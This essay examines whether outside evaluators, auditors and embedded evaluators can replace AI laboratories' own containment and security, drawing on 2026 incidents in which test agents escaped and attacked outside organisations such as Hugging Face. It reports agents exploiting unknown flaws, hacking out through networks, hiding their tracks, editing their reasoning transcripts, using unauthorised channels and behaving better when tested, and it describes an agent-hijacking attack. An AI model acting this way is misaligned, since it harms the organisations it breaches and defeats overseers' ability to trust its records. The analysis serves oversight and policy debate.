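# Can third-party safety assurance replace an AI laboratory's own security and controls?

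## What laboratories' own controls do, and what outside assurance does

AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Many of their models now work as agents, which means that a model receives a goal, then runs commands, opens websites and writes code by itself until it reaches the goal or stops. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, during tests, agents had broken into the computers of uninvolved organisations. Both laboratories then promised to let outside evaluators examine their models and working practices.

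Some critics of outside evaluators thought that ordinary computer security had failed and needed the attention more. Others thought that a company cannot hand its responsibility to an inspector. Supporters answer that outside evaluators add a check to the company's measures and do not replace any of them.

### The laboratory's own measures

Internal controls are the measures a laboratory runs itself to prevent, detect or stop harm. Suppose a laboratory sets up a few machines for a new model to attack, to test whether it can break into computers. Engineers isolate the test environment by putting those machines on a network with no route to the company's other systems or to the internet. Keeping the model inside that environment is containment. Access limits determine who may start the model and with which tools, so that staff on other projects cannot use it. For monitoring, a second program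 reads the model's commands in real time and flags any attempt to reach an address outside the test.

If the agent gets out anyway, incident response begins. The engineer on duty stops the run, cancels the passwords the agent obtained and calls the organisation whose server it accessed. The last control is the release decision, in which executives who have read the test results may hold the model back or release a version that refuses requests for help with hacking.

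A good part of this is basic security, which any well-run computing operation practises whether or not it has ever trained a model. In the same test it would include:

- network restriction: a firewall drops every connection except those to the target machines;
- least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the rights its task needs: the agent can read the task but cannot open the folder that holds the answers;
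- protected credentials: the key to the company's cloud account sits in an encrypted vault and not in a text file on the test machine;
- logging: a separate server, which the agent cannot alter, keeps a record of every command;
- alerting: a connection to an unknown address at three in the morning wakes somebody up;
- patching: staff install the published fix for a flaw in the test software before the run.

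Laboratories can use these measures without understanding what the model is trying to do. A firewall, for example, applies the same rules to a well-behaved agent and a badly behaved one, though a capable enough agent may find a hole in it. Alignment work, the research and training meant to make a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend, does require that understanding.

### What outsiders offer

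Assurance is evidence and judgement, offered to someone else, that a claim about safety or security is true. Third-party assurance comes from a body outside the laboratory, such as a nonprofit, a consulting firm or a government institute. It takes several forms, which differ considerably in what the outsider can examine.

The most familiar form of outside assurance is the evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do before its release. Researchers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026); some look for skills such as hacking or biology, others for conduct such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Laboratories also run such tests in-house. Outsiders bring specialist knowledge and think of tests that the staff did not, but they often work in a hurry. SecureBio,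 a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. More time would not remove another limit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make the results mean much outside the test settings. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

Security testers act like attackers, probing the product and the systems around it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test. In July 2025, a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, worked with OpenAI to look for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The team found two new flaws, but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with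 an agent hijacking attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to take remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

An audit checks a company's claims and practices, not only its model, against a stated standard, using non-public information. Apollo Research, a British organisation that does such work and so has an interest in it, wrote in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that auditors could examine the design of training runs, the plans for who may use a model and how, the organisation's security, and its governance. It says a security auditor would check whether people with access to a model have only as much access as they need, and whether the plan for handling incidents is adequate.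 Its distinction between deployment and security audits matters for tests of agents. A deployment audit checks whether the company has deliberately given a system too much reach, such as an internet connection, while a security audit checks whether the system has reach that nobody meant to give it.

The definition's weak point is the "stated standard". Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies they assess or what their reports must include, so much of what people now call auditing an AI laboratory is closer to giving an expert opinion.

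Outsiders can also investigate after something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, examined the case with a researcher from another nonprofit. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

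The newest form of outside assurance is the embedded evaluator, who works inside a laboratory with access meant to resemble an employee's. Six METR employees now work this way at Anthropic. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, with a few categories excluded, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An embedded evaluator can watch a training run in progress, unlike an evaluator who gets a finished model for a week.

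### Acting on a system and informing about it

A laboratory's controls act on its system, while outside assurance produces information about that system. This difference is central to the dispute over whether assurance can replace controls. In the CAISI case, the government team built a working attack on ChatGPT Agent, but the product remained just as vulnerable until OpenAI changed something. For an outsider's finding to reduce risk, the outsider has to be allowed to see the weak spot and has to recognise it. Someone with authority in the company then has to hear of it, believe it and give it priority, and the repair has to hold. A firewall that blocks a connection needs none of these steps at the moment the agent tries to connect.

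Monitoring only produces information, so it counts as a control only when it is connected to something that can intervene, such as a program that halts the run or an engineer authorized to halt it. A log that nobody reads protects no one, whether laboratory staff or outsiders were supposed to read it. In-house evaluations also need someone to act on them, and their main advantage over outside evaluations is that the results go to someone who can.

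The information from outside assurance is still useful because controls can fail without anyone noticing. A firewall rule with a typo may block nothing but look correct on the network diagram, and a test can reveal the failure. Audits can also help before they find anything. Apollo Research expects a laboratory to take more care if it knows an audit is coming and would face consequences for failing it. This is a plausible prediction rather than a measured result, and the laboratory would still have to turn that care into better controls.

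Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, reasoning that a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner is backed by a regulator with legal power over the bank. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic being able to veto them, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop a training run.

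### From July to December 2026

The dispute grew out of incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Other disclosures followed, including Anthropic's. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive cited the OpenAI incident as one of his two reasons for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading laboratory give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models, including how the company trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. Within days OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported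 in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Others objected just as quickly, including Karpf (2026), who asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be policing itself at all. In mid-September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The terms of access had not yet been settled, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

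On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document with four layers of checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists these as controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing, and a board committee that receives the reports. METR's team at Anthropic became public on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that several safety researchers found the access fell well short of what Altman had promised in September. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat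 Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed about the shortfall but thought the four were well chosen and the work was worth doing. At about the same time California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Also in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved from voluntary promises to an outline for legislation whose five principles included testing and auditing as one and embedded evaluators as another. In early December the embedded evaluators were still working under agreements negotiated with the laboratories, not under a law.

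### Four meanings of "substitute"

Outside assurance would substitute for a laboratory's own controls if it let the laboratory reduce them without increasing risk. It would complement them if it made them more valuable, as a smoke alarm does for a fire extinguisher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says third-party assessments can "complement and support" a developer's own. Whether that is right depends on which job of the internal controls is being discussed, and people in this dispute refer to at least four. Later sections examine the evidence on each.

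The most obvious function of a laboratory's own controls is to prevent harm. If an evaluator discovers an open route from the test network to the internet, the laboratory still has to close it. Outside assurance could therefore replace a firewall here only if evaluators reliably warned the laboratory, and the laboratory reliably acted, before an agent found the route. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what the testers find.

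An outsider is better placed to notice harm. Staff get used to odd behaviour or don't want to be the ones who delay a launch, and a second reader of the same records may catch what they missed or ignored. But an outside investigator who arrives in August can reconstruct what an agent did in July only from logs the laboratory kept in July, so even outside detection of harm depends on the laboratory's basic security.

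Customers and legislators cannot see a laboratory's controls, however good they are, so they have only the word of a company that gains from being believed. More internal controls would not give them better grounds for trust, but an outsider's report may, if the outsider saw enough and was free to write what it found. Both conditions are in doubt when the company under examination picks the examiner. Accenture, for instance, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools by other companies, as NPR noted.

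Outside assurance also raises the question of who is responsible when an agent does damage, and must answer to a court, the board or the organisation it broke into. No one formally proposes to shift that responsibility away from the laboratory. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's signatories as declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Critics fear a less formal shift, in which a laboratory answers questions about its own conduct by pointing to someone else's favourable report.

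## The argument that basic security should come first

Many computer security practitioners reacted to the incidents of 2026 with more irritation than alarm. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security firm Horizon3.ai, described a "collective eye roll" among them, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). His own team had an agent escape in 2019. A co-founder was running the prototype on his home network when it found the administration page of a sound card, looked up the default password on the web and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it move beyond his network and scan other systems. Antani and Evan Peña, a co-founder of another security firm, Armadin, advise companies to treat an agent like an employee who might turn on them, limiting its permissions and logging everything it does.

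If measures that plain would have prevented the recent harm, laboratories may be wrong to give so much attention to outside evaluators and alignment research. Critics usually state only parts of this argument. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm so far came through ordinary controls that were missing or misconfigured.
2. Well-known engineering would have stopped it.
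3. Audits and alignment research put no barrier of their own between an agent and the outside world.
4. Expert staff and executives' attention are scarce.
5. So effort that goes to audits and alignment first, before the ordinary controls work, is misplaced.

Logs could show the route the harm took, and staffing records could show how scarce the experts are. Whether known engineering would have stopped the harm is also an empirical question, but it is harder to answer because it depends on what agents would have done under different controls. The claim that neither audits nor alignment research blocks anything is true by definition only for audits. The conclusion that basic security should come first is a judgement about priorities, and it follows only if audits and alignment work also do little to improve the ordinary controls.

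### Who holds which part

Heidy Khlaaf comes closest to making the whole argument. She is a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. In remarks published by the institute, she accused OpenAI of "sidelining very basic engineering practices and accountability that could have perfectly prevented" the attack on Hugging Face. She also objected to talk of models going rogue. Her remarks do not cover audits or how laboratories divide their staff.

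Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames the incident more on a lack of basic systems engineering than on a failure of alignment. One of his concerns is that investigators cannot trust a record of events that the agent could alter. The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the incident on OpenAI's "sloppiness".

The claim about attention has less support. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026) relays interviews that the trade publication CSO Online held with security professionals, who reportedly complained that laboratories treat computer security as part of AI safety, consider themselves the experts in it, and reject advice from people who have built isolated environments for decades. This is a second-hand account on a blog written in the voice of an AI, so it is weak evidence of what the interviewees think. Even if the account is accurate, the complaint is about whom the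 laboratories listen to, and it does not show that evaluators are using up security staff's time.

Two other people have made statements that resemble this argument, but they agree with less of it than they may seem to. In *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, O'Brien (2026) blames dependence on a thin layer of testers and asks for "architectural" control, which comes from how a system is built. But his advice is for businesses that buy AI agents, and he does not tell laboratories to delay audits.

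Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September that a company unsure of its product's safety should not release it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That makes the company responsible and relies on a single internal control, the release decision. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents did their damage during tests, before anyone had to decide on a release. Later that month Huang signed the White House accord, which includes an external auditor or evaluator, so he does not oppose outside checks.

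### Would ordinary engineering have been enough?

The claim that ordinary controls failed fits three of the four large companies well. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, called the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026).

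OpenAI's case fits this argument less well. Fortune (2026) reported that its test environment had no direct internet access and that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. They then had to hack through the company's network to reach the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* treats the incidents as different kinds of failure, because Anthropic's models found a way out that was already open, while OpenAI's apparently recognised the boundary and treated it as an obstacle. Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular therefore went too far when he said that OpenAI did not appear to have taken "any basic measures" to isolate the model, a remark that Newstex's *From simulation to reality* repeats.

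An unknown flaw only partly excuses OpenAI. Security engineers expect some barriers to fail and put others behind them, so that whoever gets through the first has few permissions and sets off an alarm. Nobody can patch an unknown flaw, but a company can remove a connection that the test does not need, along with any undiscovered flaws in it. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI made roughly this criticism to The Stack when he questioned why the isolated agents could reach a caching proxy, an intermediary server that fetches and stores files for other machines. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety worker says that three warning signs should have alerted the company to how serious the agents' actions were, and that it failed to respond adequately to any of them.

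*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, accepts part of this critique. It concludes that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. But it rejects the idea that laboratories need only apply thirty-year-old methods to a new kind of software, and it does not consider the control of agents a solved problem.

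The critique is weakest in its claim that basic controls would have prevented the incident. It is easy in hindsight to name a control that would have closed the route the agents took, but agents that persistent might have found another, and the only direct test would be to run them again in a rebuilt environment. Some specialists also doubt that the existing tools are good enough. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that his research group had published work a year earlier on new kinds of software and hardware to make escapes harder (*When AI goes rogue*, 2026), which suggests that containment is not yet routine. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois faults OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. An agent that runs for a long time can acquire new capabilities along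 the way, and Alabi wants each change to trigger a fresh decision about its tools and whether it should continue, which a conventional access list does not do.

The tests also ran without some of the usual safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards, and that Anthropic's models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. A laboratory that wants to know how well a model can hack needs a version that will try. But containing that version then depends almost entirely on the test environment, so a company that removes a model's safeguards has more reason than usual to check that the environment is secure.

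### What the basics would look like in writing

Critics who ask for "the basics" rarely specify how much security would be enough. Lowery's *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns* (2026) at least lists four measures: least privilege, separate test and production systems, logging and a kill switch. A laboratory could adopt all four and still implement each of them badly.

The best-known attempt to grade a laboratory's security is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last, from amateurs up to the most capable states' highest-priority operations. A laboratory can use these levels to set a target and say which attackers it expects to resist,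 and an outsider can ask for the evidence.

RAND's levels, however, are about theft. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* points out that they do not show whether a test environment will hold an agent that is trying to get out. Access limits and network restrictions help with both problems, but a laboratory could guard its weights well and still run hacking tests in an environment that an agent could escape.

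The article, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a scheme from March 2026 that comes closer to what the critics want, though it is still under community review. It divides a sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, into seven layers:

- separation from the host machine
- limits on memory, disk and processor time
- access to files
- access to the network
- handling of credentials
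- limits on destructive or unauthorised actions
- records of what the agent did

Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing enforces the limit, and a 1 means the agent could ignore it. A 2 means software enforces a limit that the agent cannot get round from inside but an operator could reconfigure. A 3 means the core of the operating system enforces the limit irreversibly, and a 4 means the limit is structural. According to Hermes, instructions told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when in fact they had access. An instruction in a prompt would score 1 at best, however firmly worded. An ordinary firewall rule might reach 2, because an operator could still undo it with a typing error.

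No American state law requires a laboratory to reach any such level. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as saying that nothing in the laws of California, New York and Illinois requires safety practices to meet a "minimum bar for quality". Illinois will require third-party audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good. This gives the critics a strong case for putting basic security first, because an auditor who arrives before anyone has written down the basics can certify that a company is faithfully carrying out a poor plan. But the example also counts against leaving auditors out, since a written standard is of limited use to outsiders if nobody independent checks that companies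 meet it.

### From "no barrier" to "misplaced effort"

Critics can point to two cases in which bringing in an outside party gave the laboratory one more boundary to get wrong, which is worse than a missing barrier. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside testing partner, Irregular, left the models with internet access, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the same firm.

But audits can matter without blocking anything. Mickens drew almost the opposite lesson from the incidents than the critics did. He noted that the public cannot fully verify either company's account, and he cited the security principle that more eyes find more problems. If outside reviewers find weak firewalls, time spent with them is partly time spent on basic security. The critique is stronger against evaluators who test only what a model knows than against auditors who examine the network.

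The claim about scarcity has the least evidence. It holds only if evaluation and alignment use the same people who would otherwise secure the test environments. A researcher who studies how models reason may not be good at configuring a network, so moving that person might gain little. Laboratories can also buy help, and Axios found a growing market of start-ups that secure test environments for AI. Executives' time is more plausibly scarce, since the same few people decide on launches, security budgets and what evaluators may see.

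### Does talk of rogue models excuse the laboratory?

Critics also say that calling a model "rogue" or "misaligned" makes an engineering failure sound like something that happened to the company. Khlaaf thinks this description benefits OpenAI because it absolves the company and makes its product sound unstoppable. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's first announcement a "masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed the breach. Olson (2026) argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience and distract from what people at OpenAI failed to do.

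Newport supports this argument with the claim that the agents did not go rogue. They were taking part in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and such systems are meant to get round network restrictions and break into servers.

That explains why the agents attacked something, but not why they concealed what they were doing. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and modify the transcripts of their own reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they communicated through unauthorised channels, and calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks. OpenAI has an interest in how people describe the incident, but Manning doesn't obviously share it. None of this requires the agents to have an inner life. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*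 finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition, but still sees reason for concern in what they did.

Even if the models were misaligned, that is a poor excuse for failing to contain them, especially if OpenAI knew of the danger, as it may have. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported that models had already escaped from their environments in earlier tests, and that OpenAI then received warnings that the way it trained models might end in a runaway hacking attack. If so, the alignment problem made good containment more urgent, and OpenAI is responsible for both.

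The accusation also fits OpenAI better than it fits the industry as a whole, because the other three companies blamed misconfiguration. Even OpenAI faces the opposite complaint from the blogger thezvi, who welcomes its expensive new safeguards but faults the company for still treating the matter as a practical engineering problem.

### Why containment may not keep up

thezvi disagrees with OpenAI about the nature of the underlying problem, and does not see how the company can meet the challenges ahead that way, even if its ordinary engineering improves radically. A more specific reason for doubt is that basic security deals best with flaws people already know about. Staff can install a fix only after someone has found the hole. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used at least one previously unknown vulnerability over several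 months, and a more capable agent should find such flaws more often. Antani is right that escapes are old news, but his prototype got out with a default password and a badly set firewall. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes the Hugging Face attack as the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of agents designing and carrying out an attack of that kind.

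A simple calculation shows why the model's conduct matters as well as the walls. The expected number of escapes is roughly

*N* × *a* × *s*

where *N* is the number of test runs, *a* is the share of runs in which an agent tries to leave, and *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Take invented figures: 100,000 runs, an attempt in one run out of 100, and success in one attempt out of 1,000. The laboratory should then expect one escape. If a better model succeeds in one attempt out of 100 against the same walls, it should expect ten. To get back to one, engineers can make the walls ten times harder to breach, or alignment researchers can make attempts ten times rarer.

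If containment is the only safeguard and does not improve, the safety margin shrinks with each stronger model. The margin shrinks further if agents share what they find, because one agent's discovery raises the chance of success for all the others. Alignment research, if it works, reduces escapes like better containment does, because fewer agents try to get out, so it is wrong to say that it adds no barrier.

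The safety margin does not have to shrink as models become more capable, because engineers can improve the controls too. AI as Normal Technology is cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, given enough investment in research, usable tools and the organisational changes companies need to adopt them. This requires more than the basics, but it is still mostly engineering and management.

A model's alignment is much harder to inspect than a firewall's rules, and nobody can measure *a* with much confidence. Models may recognise when they are being tested, and agents that edit their own transcripts undermine the evidence. Alan Chan, Manning's colleague at GovAI, described the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records as "super, super unreliable".

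Good conduct also depends on the model having the facts right. Anthropic's models had been told that everything around them was simulated, so they appear to have mistaken the real companies they attacked for part of the exercise. A model that would never knowingly attack a stranger could make the same mistake, and only a working barrier would stop the attack.

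## The argument that laboratories are outsourcing responsibility

Critics who want basic security first can still welcome outside evaluators once that security is in place. Others object even to competent evaluators, because they think these outsiders take over responsibilities that a company should keep. Some mean the job of proving that a model is safe, and others mean the public blame when it turns out not to be. Critics also worry that a favourable audit will release a developer from its legal duty to take care or from paying for damage.

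### Who has to prove that a model is safe

The complaint about proof comes from *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI. The essay criticises organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute.

Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they differ widely on how likely this is and how to prevent it. Given this uncertainty about so large a danger, the author thinks a company that wants to carry on should first have to prove "beyond a shadow of doubt" that its work will not kill everyone. Evaluators start from the opposite assumption, that a company may proceed unless someone outside it shows that a particular model is dangerous. Charities and governments pay for outsiders to try to show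 this.

The burden of proof matters most when a test finds nothing. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, and that nobody should rely on them as the main way of making AI safe. Suppose evaluators run a model 100 times and never see it try to leave the test environment. If the runs are independent and resemble later use, the evaluators can be about 95 per cent confident that the model tries in fewer than 3 runs out of 100. (With no attempts in *n* runs, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.) A laboratory that then runs the model 100,000 times could still face up to 3,000 attempts. On this evidence, the laboratory may go ahead if outsiders have to prove danger, but not if it has to prove safety.

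The essay demands proof of safety beyond doubt, but laboratories have no test that could provide it either, so such a rule would in practice stop work on the most advanced systems. The author would welcome that, and openly wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Readers who would accept some risk for the benefits need a lower standard of proof, but they can still require the company to meet it.

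Drug regulation does this without giving up outside scrutiny. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that American drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company supplies the evidence, and an outside body judges whether it is good enough. Hatheway distrusts AI companies' assurances about as much as the essay's author does, yet she wants more outside testing, by a network of independent institutes with their own money and computers.

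A proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026 divides the work similarly. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes it. The developer would write a report on the risks of its models. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, question the company and get access to its most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review of whether the report was adequate and rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and which of the company's main claims it disputed.

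Outside evaluation can leave the burden of proof with the developer, who makes the case that a model is safe to release while the evaluator looks for flaws in it. The burden shifts to the evaluator when, by rule or custom, a release goes ahead unless the evaluator finds something alarming.

Even under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator's published disagreement would not keep a model off the market. Amodei went further in an essay released with the proposal, comparing advanced models to aircraft and arguing that authorities should block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards. Aviation regulators, however, have let manufacturers' own staff do part of the certifying, which complicates the comparison. Hatheway thinks that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She was criticising an earlier White House plan to let federal agencies look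 at models before release, but her criticism applies equally to a private evaluator whose objections a company may ignore.

### Evaluation before there were rules

The essay also argues that evaluation makes sense only if the law requires companies to act on the results. When Apollo Research explained how its work was supposed to reduce risk, its first two assumptions were that regulations would require independent audits and would require action after a worrying result. The author replies that no such regulation exists, and believes that no outside evaluation has ever led anyone to block, delay or restrict a model before release. On this view, evaluators did harm by drawing in money and people who might otherwise have worked on getting such laws passed.

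Several commenters on LessWrong thought this was wrong or overstated. One listed existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an AI law in South Korea. This commenter believed that evaluators' work had often been instrumental in getting them passed, but did not explain how in any particular case. Another mentioned the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety and security chapter calls for external evaluations.

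Others defended introducing voluntary evaluations before legislation. They argued that legislators find it hard to write a rule before anyone has worked out how to carry it out technically, and that once evaluators exist, a law only has to make compulsory what some companies already do voluntarily. The commenter who listed the laws also answered the point about proof with the history of medicines. American companies could once sell whatever drugs they liked, and they did not have the full duty to prove a drug both safe and effective before sale until 1962, after a public disaster and decades of weaker rules. The public had to win the argument for requiring proof before it could put that burden on the companies.

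The record in California gives these replies some support. The committee's analysis names several bills that would have required independent audits of AI systems. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, both lost their audit requirements before reaching the governor. By July 2026 California had enacted no such requirement. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce gave one reason when writing about another bill: the trade of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures or rules for auditors' conduct. The groups may have had other motives, but they could still use the lack of qualified auditors as an argument against audit laws. Having more working evaluators makes that argument harder to use.

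One commenter who sympathised with the essay raised a different problem. Evaluators often report that a model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe, which may leave a legislator who knows little about AI less worried than the overall situation warrants. Honest evaluators could therefore slow regulation without lobbying against it. This is a guess about how people react to accurate news, and the commenter gave no example of a legislator who had reacted that way.

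Illinois has now met the first of Apollo's two assumptions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the state's SB 315 the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), suggests the law may mark the next phase of regulation, in which companies have to show that their safety processes work as intended rather than just describe them.

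The second assumption, that a worrying result triggers a legal duty to act, still mostly does not hold. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that an Illinois auditor's report must include recommendations. However, the bill does not require anyone to adopt them, and it gives nobody the power to stop a release because of the auditor's findings. The author is therefore out of date on whether laws require audits, but still largely right about what happens after a worrying result.

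### Borrowed credibility and shared blame

A laboratory that has invited a respected evaluator can mention this in every announcement. The essay's author objects that evaluators display laboratories as partners on their websites, and that outsiders take the evaluators' silence about extinction to mean nothing is urgent. Evaluators do publish disclaimers, such as UK AISI's statement that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". But someone who sees only the institute's name in a press release will not read that statement.

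After a failure, the same name could help a company share the blame, because the company could say that independent experts had looked and raised no alarm. The essay gives no example of a laboratory that escaped some of the blame this way, and the charge is mostly a prediction for now.

There are smaller signs of how laboratories might outsource responsibility. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) attribute the break-ins by Anthropic's models to a contractor accidentally connecting a testing environment to the internet. This summary may be accurate, but it omits that Anthropic could have checked the connection. The contractor had helped run the test and had not vouched for Anthropic's safety, so this is not a case of a company using an auditor to avoid responsibility. But even though Freedman and Hadfield argue for stricter oversight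 of laboratories, part of the blame in their account falls on a second company.

Anthropic addressed the charge when it announced its arrangement with Accenture in September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability, but help to make it more verifiable", and that the safety of Anthropic's models "remains our responsibility".

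Anthropic gave up nothing by making the statement, which did not specify to whom the company is accountable or what should happen to it after a failure. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* paraphrases Anthropic as keeping "ultimate liability", but the company wrote of accountability and responsibility, neither of which commits it to pay anybody. The financial arrangement also leaves the two firms with little independence from each other. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly until public or pooled funding exists, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

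The statement still has some value. If an agent escapes while Accenture's staff are on site, Anthropic cannot easily blame them without contradicting itself, and journalists and opposing lawyers will be able to quote the statement.

The claim about verifiability is more interesting because outside findings can add to a laboratory's blame. Suppose an evaluator warns a laboratory in March that its test network has an open route to the internet, and in June an agent uses that route. The warning makes the laboratory look negligent when it might otherwise have seemed unlucky, but only if other people learn of it. If the report stays confidential and the laboratory quotes the flattering parts, the evaluator's reputation protects the laboratory instead. Who gets the blame therefore depends heavily on whether evaluators may publish what they find, regardless of how good their tests are.

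When California's legislators set up a scheme for designating AI auditors under SB 813, they seem to have considered that companies might use it to gain credibility. The agency in charge must display a prominent statement that publishing its criteria does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. This protects the state's reputation, but the law does not require a comparable notice when a company advertises that a private auditor has looked at its model.

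### What the laws and agreements provide

An outside audit could discharge a developer's legal duty, reduce its liability, or change neither. The legal texts differ on this, partly because several do not require an audit.

| Measure | Outside audit | Developer's own duty and liability |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (signed 2026) | Required yearly from 2028 | Left in place |
| California SB 813 (signed 2026) | Voluntary | Not discharged; a court may weigh the audit as evidence |
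| California AB 1405 (signed 2026) | Covers the conduct of auditors | Not the subject of the bill |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | No audit that could discharge it |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories commit to external evaluations | Left in place; following the code helps to demonstrate compliance |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Licensed verifiers | Depends on the final text |
| White House accord | One of four voluntary layers | No legal effect |

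#### Illinois

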